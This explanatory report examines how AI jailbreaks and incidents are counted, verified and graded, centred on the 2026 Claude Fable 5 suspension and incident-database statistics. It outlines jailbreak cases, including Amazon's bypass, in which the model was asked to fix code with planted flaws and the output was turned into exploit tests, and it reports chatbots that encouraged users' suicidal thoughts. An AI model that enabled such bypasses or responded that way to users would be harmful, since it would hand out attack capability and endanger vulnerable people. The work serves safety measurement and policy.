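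Like developers, the bounty company 0DIN pays for jailbreaks. It buys them for many developers' models and sells tools for testing against them. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator spread widely online, and days later Anthropic suspended the model, citing a US government directive. Someone who followed the news would have counted one jailbreak. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that eleven jailbreaks already in 0DIN's catalogue had worked on the model on its first day. 0DIN benefits from making the problem look large, but Hall praised the result, since 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The publicity around Fable 5 would have suggested that newer models were easier to jailbreak.

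Criminals can make money from jailbreaks too. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. The seller of such a tool loses income if the model's developer learns how it works and blocks it. Such sales therefore reduce the share of found jailbreaks that get reported, especially for capable models, because buyers will pay more for a jailbreak that unlocks something useful.

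Finders who want attention, by contrast, have to publish, and a jailbreak of a famous model attracts more of it than the same jailbreak of an obscure one. This inflates the counts for well-known models. These finders also favour jailbreaks that make a good screenshot. A responsible finder can post a chatbot's obscene poem but can't safely post its instructions for making a nerve agent, so the public record overrepresents less dangerous failures.

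### Academic credit

The best evidence of what happens when people gain status from a count comes from software security. *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, by Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, identified 304 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 in which researchers claimed CVEs as their own discoveries. The number of CVEs claimed rose from 174 in the 2020 papers to 559 in the 2024 papers. At least two experts checked what had happened to the bug report behind each of the 1,803 CVEs.

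| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,135 | 63% |
| Confirmed but not fixed | 54 | 3% |
| Number reserved, details still withheld | 274 | 15% |
| Too little public information to judge | 161 | 9% |
| Software apparently abandoned | 101 | 6% |
| Rejected by the software's maintainers | 52 | 3% |
| Ignored by the software's maintainers | 26 | 1% |

The paper's abstract states that 34% of the CVEs were unconfirmed or disputed, which makes the problem sound worse than it is. Nearly half of those are reserved numbers, many from recent papers whose flaws may turn out to be real. Maintainers rejected only 52 CVEs. But a few cases look bad for the researchers. One paper, for example, listed three CVEs for bugs that developers had closed as invalid before the authors could have submitted it.

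The team also surveyed 103 people, mostly academics who review or write security papers. 71% said they try to get CVEs for the vulnerabilities they find, and 35% had seen reviewers ask for CVEs when a paper had none. More than half wrongly believed that somebody must verify a vulnerability before it gets a CVE. When the vendor has no numbering authority of its own, a researcher can get a CVE from an outside body with little or no checking. Those bodies had issued almost all the CVEs that maintainers opposed or ignored.

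CVEs may not actually help a paper. The team showed each reviewer one of two versions of an invented abstract, mentioning either "several CVEs" or "several vulnerabilities", and found no statistically significant difference in how reviewers rated its real-world impact. But the belief that CVEs help can affect authors' behaviour even if it is wrong.

Academic credit therefore makes researchers more likely to report what they find, which raises r. It also adds to counts by encouraging entries for things that aren't security flaws, and the formula has no term for those. Software vendors have the opposite incentive. Many can issue CVE numbers for their own products, and several survey respondents said that some do so reluctantly because a CVE looks bad. A vendor's CVE count may therefore be low because it controls its own numbering and dislikes publicity.

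AI research mostly lacks this reward. In a larger set of papers going back to 1999, Schloegel and colleagues found that papers on fuzzing mentioned an average of 7.6 CVEs each, while papers on attacks against machine-learning models mentioned only 0.05. Academics who break AI models get credit for publishing the attack, and they have less to gain from filing each flaw in a database.

### Floods of poor reports

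AI tools have made it easy to write a report that looks convincing, and some people submit these in the hope of a reward. Most of the security reports that curl receives, for example, describe no real vulnerability. Hale (2026) explained in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026. In October, Garland (2026) reported in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software amid similar complaints. Anthropic's rules require a working demonstration with every report and let its staff close AI-written false positives.

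The flood of invalid reports raises the number of submissions but can lower the number of real flaws on record. Genuine reports wait longer to be read, and when a company freezes its bounty, people who were looking for flaws to earn money have less reason to continue. If the number of recorded flaws then drops, the software may seem to have improved.

Developers could reasonably worry that the same thing would happen to an open, paid programme for jailbreaks. This is a practical reason to screen applicants, separate from the concern about dangerous information. Anthropic has said it kept a jailbreak bounty invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback.

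### Proposals for a shared channel

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and recipients rarely pass reports on, so a finder may have to report the same flaw to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A busy finder will probably notify only one or two, which leaves the counts of reported flaws too low for the other affected models.

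FLARE-AI, a tool that Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, lets a finder write one report for all recipients. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise the finder fills in a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool then suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report, and the finder decides who gets it. At launch it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tested the usability of early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had already found, but the test didn't measure whether people report more with the tool.

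The CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University plans to connect FLARE-AI to VINCE, its system for coordinating vulnerability reports. According to the university, CERT could then issue CVE numbers for AI flaws and alert every affected vendor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year round, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaws, after which finders could publish with credit and collect a reward that the developers fund jointly. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. CERT has done much of this for software since 1988. The plan depends on developers agreeing to join, and developers that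 want to hide flaws have less reason to agree than others.

The US government is planning a clearinghouse with a similar name but a different purpose. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would handle AI-scale reporting of software vulnerabilities and would also take in reports through VINCE. The official reporting channels have also split again. CERT/CC announced in *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would open its own portal in September 2026 and accept vulnerability reports only there after 17 November. CERT's older portal stays open, so a finder now has to know which of the two to use.

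A shared reporting channel would improve comparisons between developers even if many people who find flaws still didn't report them, because the share of found flaws that get reported would be more equal. One report would add to the record of every model the flaw affected, including models whose makers have no channel today. But counts from before and after the channel opened would be hard to compare. GitHub's numbering of old advisories made 2026 look like an unusually bad year for software, and a model released just after a shared channel opened could likewise look worse than its predecessor because of the change in how flaws were recorded.

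## How one report is counted, checked and graded for severity

Before counting a report, someone has to decide whether it describes one flaw or several, whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Record-keepers make these decisions differently, so two catalogues can give different counts for the same model even if they start from identical reports.

### What counts as one jailbreak

Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in how people divide vulnerabilities into entries. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier while another gives each its own. They consider this the most common source of trouble in vulnerability statistics, because analysts rarely know that the practice varies. Some vendors announce one vulnerability several times because it affects several products that contain the same code. Mozilla, by contrast, grouped 316 Firefox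 bugs under three CVE entries.

Jailbreaks are even harder to separate and count. Unlike most software bugs, a jailbreak has no specific location in the code where one fix would remove it, so "one jailbreak" could mean a single prompt, a technique, a technique as used on one model, or a family of similar techniques.

Suppose a tester finds a method of disguising forbidden requests, and the method has four variants. All four work on model A, and two also work on model B. The tester saves 10 working prompts for model A and 30 for model B.

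| What counts as one jailbreak | Model A | Model B | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family of variants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A variant on one model | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A prompt | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If the catalogue lists families, the models tie. If it lists variants, model A looks twice as bad as model B, and if it lists prompts, model B looks three times as bad as model A. A catalogue that listed each variant once, whichever models it worked on, would have four entries.

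The number of families of techniques comes closest to the number of flaws, at least if all the variants in a family exploit the same weakness and one repair would stop them all. The number of prompts mostly reflects how long the tester kept going after the method had started to work. But somebody has to decide how similar two techniques must be to belong to the same family, and very broad families hide real differences between models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack, 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, so each model could have had at most four jailbreaks if they were counted by family, but thousands if they were counted by harmful request.

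The word "universal" has no fixed threshold either. FAR.AI's threshold covers one domain at a time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the word to a technique that works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. It also describes how the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Catalogues might differ on whether to record that as one improved jailbreak or two separate ones.

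### Errors in checking

Christey and Martin use the term "measurement bias" for errors in how people analyse, verify and catalogue a flaw. A finder may report something that isn't a vulnerability or exaggerate its severity, while the vendor may understate it. Database staff may overlook an affected version. They tend to score a vague report for the worst possible impact, so it can get a higher severity score than a precise one.

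Someone checking a reported jailbreak has to establish which model produced the answer, whether the answer is correct, and whether it would help anyone do harm. A screenshot is rarely enough to establish any of this, and the automated judges that many testers use make mistakes.

These checks can change how a report is counted and graded, as the best-known jailbreak claim of 2026 shows. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. An outsider could easily attribute an answer to the wrong model, because Fable 5's service routes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

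Anthropic also disputed that Pliny's method was a jailbreak of its safety system. Its strongest safeguards are classifiers that run separately from the main model, and persuading the model to drop a refusal doesn't disable them. That rule is defensible, but a catalogue that followed it would leave out techniques that defeat only one layer of protection, which many existing catalogues include.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

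Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations received it.

Both models were offline three days later. Amazon researchers had written a report describing a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat.

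Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

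Some people blamed the suspension on the wrong jailbreak. Hall called Pliny's the proximate cause, and Aixploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* went straight from the government's belief in a jailbreak to Pliny's claim. The evidence that Amazon's report led to the suspension is much stronger. Axios's sources and Anthropic both named it, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both the company and the government, which doesn't describe Pliny. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) mentions a bypass without saying whose it was. Someone compiling a count from such stories could easily merge two findings into one.

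One jailbreak could also have been counted as several. CNAS mentioned reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Axios reported only that the other companies had called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The other companies may all have been passing on Amazon's finding.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris did not consider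 this a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help.

Amazon's worry was more specific and centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that shows how someone could exploit a flaw, according to people familiar with it cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Kahn, in *‘Fix this code’* (2026), added that a model has to find flaws before it can fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

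Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Amazon's researchers had obtained exploit code for one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce it too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. Its newest models were offline, and the order could hurt a planned share listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026), which drew on news agency reports. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter with a similar argument about other models, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper.

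Even if the result is entirely correct, it is too narrow to settle officials' concern. Amazon's test code contained both known and planted flaws, and Anthropic says the ones found were simple. If so, weaker models would find them whether or not the technique also unlocked Fable 5's greater abilities. To rule out that it did, someone would have to test the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

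Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post in which Sacks set out the administration's position. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. The warning also came from a company that had invested billions in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), a security writer with no part in the dispute thought that if Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak, it made sense to restrict it like Mythos 5.

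The government's assessment is hard to check because its letter gave no technical details. The two sides were already fighting over military uses of Anthropic's models, though Sacks denied any connection. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

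Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This supports the government's view that the company could address the finding. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which fits Moussouris's warning that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

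The number of known jailbreaks of Fable 5 in mid-June therefore depended on how they were counted. It was zero if only universal jailbreaks counted, one or two going by news reports, and eleven by 0DIN's catalogue test.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic responded to the episode by drafting a scale for grading jailbreaks, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and describes it as an early draft. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. A grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

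| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
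| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Graders may raise the level, for instance when nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while help with a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

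A scale like this fixes a defect of raw counts, which treat each of those examples as one jailbreak. But it doesn't give a single total for each model, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below without giving an exact factor. If the factor is five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low ones, so a model with one critical jailbreak is worse than a model with 50 low ones. If the factor is three, one critical jailbreak equals only 27 low ones, and the model with 50 low ones is worse. Reporting the number at each level is safer.

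The scale would not have settled the dispute over Amazon's report. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero or close to it, which would make the finding informational or low. If officials were right that the technique gave access to the abilities of Mythos, the gain would be high, and the technique was also easy to use. Both sides could have applied the same four criteria and reached very different grades, because they disagreed about the size of the gain. Only further testing could establish that, but with a common scale they would at least have known which test to run.

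Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today the same behaviour is graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. So a jailbreak's grade can fall when a rival company releases a stronger model, and rise when someone publishes the technique, even if the model it works on hasn't changed. Grades are comparable only if people assign them at about the same time.

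This makes the scale better for estimating expected harm than for comparing safeguards. A weak model with almost no safeguards may have only low-grade jailbreaks, because it can't do anything beyond what existing tools can do, while a strong model with good safeguards may have a single high-grade jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) objects that the scale leaves out where a model is used, although a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do far less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The article also suggests that an independent body, rather than the model's developer, should grade jailbreaks. Its example is OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author has a stake in this suggestion as a founding member of that project.

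CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and then grade it. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, although the Fable 5 episode suggests that a government can have conflicts of its own. CNAS's proposed criteria are similar to Anthropic's but also include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task.

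### How few known flaws attackers use

Even an accurate severity grade describes what attackers could do with a flaw, and most software flaws are never exploited. In a USENIX (2019) column, the security researcher Dan Geer passed on figures from Brian Martin, Christey's co-author. Of 199,311 vulnerabilities that Geer describes as very severe, 6,244 had a public exploit, 3,048 had a private one and 2,350 had a proof of concept, or 5.8% in all. Because 199,311 looks too large to include only severe flaws, the percentage may describe Martin's whole database. It also measures how many flaws have exploit code, rather than how many attackers have exploited. The share exploited could be smaller, but attackers also have exploits that never become public.

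The number of known flaws can also grow without a matching growth in attacks, as Gamblin and Leverett's figures for 2026 suggest. Severity scores don't reliably identify the flaws that attackers will choose, either. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by severity score alone worked no better than choosing at random. Security teams therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. According to the same article, teams that use it can get the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

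Calculating a similar share for jailbreaks would require a list of known jailbreaks and a record of which ones turn up in real misuse. Developers publish some evidence of misuse, but they don't count it by jailbreak. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and catalogued the techniques their owners had used to attack computer systems. Its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Neither an account nor an operation corresponds to one jailbreak, because many people can use the same jailbreak, and some misuse needs none when each request looks harmless.

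The closest thing to a direct check is Anthropic's review of how people used Fable 5 in its first days. The company told SecurityWeek that it had found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The review covered a very short period, and Anthropic could have missed the most skilful attackers. But the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so its staff could search that data for techniques already on public lists and publish the share of them that people had used to cause harm.

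## Incident counts and the amount of use behind them

Incidents come from use rather than from deliberate searching, so a chatbot with a hundred million users will turn up in more news stories about harm than one with a hundred thousand, even if its answers are better. For incidents, the counterpart of the earlier formula is a simple product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that reach the record

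Suppose two chatbots differ both in popularity and in how often they cause harm.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents that happen | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share that reaches the record | 2% | 2% |
| Incidents on record | 40 | 10 |

Chatbot A has four times as many recorded incidents, but a conversation with chatbot B is five times as likely to lead to an incident. Dividing each count by use gives 0.04 recorded incidents per million conversations for A and 0.2 for B, which correctly shows the fivefold difference. This works only because the same share of each chatbot's incidents is recorded. If journalists followed A so closely that 10% of its incidents were recorded, A would have 200 recorded incidents, and the two recorded rates would be equal.

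*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that outside self-driving cars, almost nobody can divide incident counts by the amount of use, because companies rarely have to disclose how much people use their systems. The right unit of use is also open to dispute. For a hospital AI system, the number of harmed patients could be divided by the number of outputs the system generated, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an output, or the number of patient visits during which the system was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could look hundreds of times rarer per output than per visit.

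### How incidents get into the databases

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Both depend mainly on news coverage. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database and human editors decide what to include. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, though some set up alerts or run searches.

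The OECD's automated monitor uses a language model to sort groups of news articles about the same event into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that stays in the news for longer can be counted as several incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues were writing, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database 1,460.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly total was below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure.

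Totals for past years keep changing because editors add old events. In September 2026, new entries on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and a case from the news in 2022 of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife. The yearly total covers many kinds of technology, so a rise may not involve chatbots, let alone a particular model.

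Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry in an incident database. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Small differences at each stage multiply. If 80% of one kind of incident and 60% of another pass each stage, the database ends up with 26% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Databases tend to include dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim and usually miss slow harm spread over many people.

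The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for the amount of press coverage rather than the amount of use. If reporters wrote twice as many stories about AI investment, the share would fall even if no one were any safer.

These databases still shape public opinion. Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat the episode as a warning that people readily accept informal claims based on incident data. But in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, the database's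 founder and a co-author of that paper, lists the Guardian's story among the database's achievements.

### A check against California's crash records

Abraham and colleagues tested whether the AI Incident Database shows how the danger from a technology is changing. They chose self-driving cars because California has a much fuller record of them. Companies that test them on public roads there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

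The team took 75 self-driving incidents from the database, based on 565 news reports from July 2014 to February 2025. They assigned each month to one of six phases based on how far its count was above or below the average and whether counts were rising or falling. The phases, adapted from the way health agencies track epidemics, range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The team then did the same with California's collision records and compared the results from January 2019 onwards.

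The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that two sets of labels achieve:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 0.062 is only slightly better than chance agreement, which would be 0, while perfect agreement would be 1. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Late reporting doesn't explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

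The κ figure makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the team labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". California recorded at least one collision every month, so the two sources' labels could not match in those 46 months. In the other 39 months, the labels matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. (The dates in the paper span only 74 months, an error that may affect these figures slightly.) The two sources also cover different cars. The 75 incidents apparently include Teslas under human supervision and some events outside California, which the team removed only for a later part of the study. But the weak correlation between the monthly counts doesn't depend on the labels and supports the same conclusion.

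Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles driven fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

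The team also read the Californian reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. They take this as evidence that experts can learn things from the database that a statistical model can't show. The evidence is weak because anyone who knows the industry would already have known about these events. The turning points also reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, as the paper acknowledges, rather than in how safe each car was.

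No usage figures exist for deepfakes, so the team used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub as a stand-in. After adjusting for that and for media attention, they dated a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Changing the statistical model's settings didn't alter this result, but every version relied on the same stand-in. A program's popularity on GitHub mostly reflects interest among programmers, and one person can use a single program to make thousands of fakes.

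Incident data have also differed from expert opinion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the expert ranking of risks by OWASP, a software security organisation, with a ranking based on incidents. Agreement, measured by a weighted κ that penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the data can't rule out agreement no better than chance. Neither ranking can serve as the truth, as California's crash records could, so the result doesn't show which one is wrong.

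### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with such poor data. The analyst first writes a monitoring question in a fixed form: among certain people, systems or conversations exposed to a certain harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? This forces the analyst to decide at the start what to count and what to divide by. The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and exposure, meaning opportunities for that harm, in two successive periods, using a method that depends on the available evidence.

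| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative record exists, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Combining indirect measures | Several sources each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No usable figures exist, but specialists can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

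An incident database usually gives only a lower bound on harm, because the true total can't be smaller than the number of real events on record. The overall result is only as certain as its least certain part.

The analyst then compares the two trends. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has risen. Leaving aside trends that are flat, there are four possible trajectories:

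| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The trend in incidents is easier to estimate than the total number because a constant bias cancels out. If a database captures 2% of incidents in each of two years, the ratio between the years is still right. But press interest in AI has not been constant, and if the share of incidents that get reported doubles, the count will rise as much as if harm had doubled.

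The analyst states how far off each estimate could be. A program then draws many random values within those limits and reports how often each trajectory occurs. Draws with no clear trend count as unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a useful result because it shows which data are missing. They couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Similarly, outsiders don't know how many people try to misuse a model through jailbreaks, so they can't tell whether a low number of incidents reflects strong safeguards or few attempts.

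### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is the number of conversations, in each of 2024 and 2025, in which a person in the United States turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The team started with the incident databases, using a language model to search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one suicide. The harm in the twelve from 2025 was assessed at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of these entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three described whole groups. Two of the group entries accounted for nearly all of the total. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed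 to promote harm.

Taken at face value, the assessed harm rose at least 5,000-fold in a year, while the number of entries rose sixfold. OpenAI's statement also seems to belong in the denominator, with the amount of use, because people who mention suicide to a chatbot risk a bad answer but don't necessarily get one. The OECD's monitor was no easier to use. It had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

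For better estimates, the team used figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The team also used OpenAI's published test results to estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It applied these rates to all chatbots, which it estimated had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

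| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The trajectory is therefore "mitigating". Chatbots failed less often per conversation in 2025 than in 2024, but they did more harm in total.

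Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they made rough allowances for error, 58.6% of the random draws were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating. The estimated shares of bad responses are probably too high, because OpenAI's test results came from especially challenging conversations. The downward trend could still hold despite that bias, but it also depends on other companies' chatbots having improved as much as ChatGPT, whose share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If all the others had stayed at 60% bad responses and ChatGPT had two thirds of the use in 2025, the overall share of bad responses that year would have been about 42%, which is still an improvement but a smaller one.

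Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. By the paper's figures, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number was therefore back to roughly where it started, although use had grown sevenfold. The rise in the yearly total came from the months before the better models arrived.

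These averages may be a poor measure of the risk to the most vulnerable people. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps that tend to agree with whatever the user says. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and these apps separately.

### Side effects and crashes

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have estimated how many side effects go unreported. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with those detected by other means. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes their findings. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

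The width of that range matters more than the median when comparing drugs. If 82% of a drug's side effects go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 cases, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000. Two drugs with the same number of reports could therefore have a ninefold difference in actual cases.

Severe reactions aren't always reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported about 72% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions to drugs. Publicity probably changes the share reported too, since a doctor who has just read about a side effect is more likely to recognise and report the next case.

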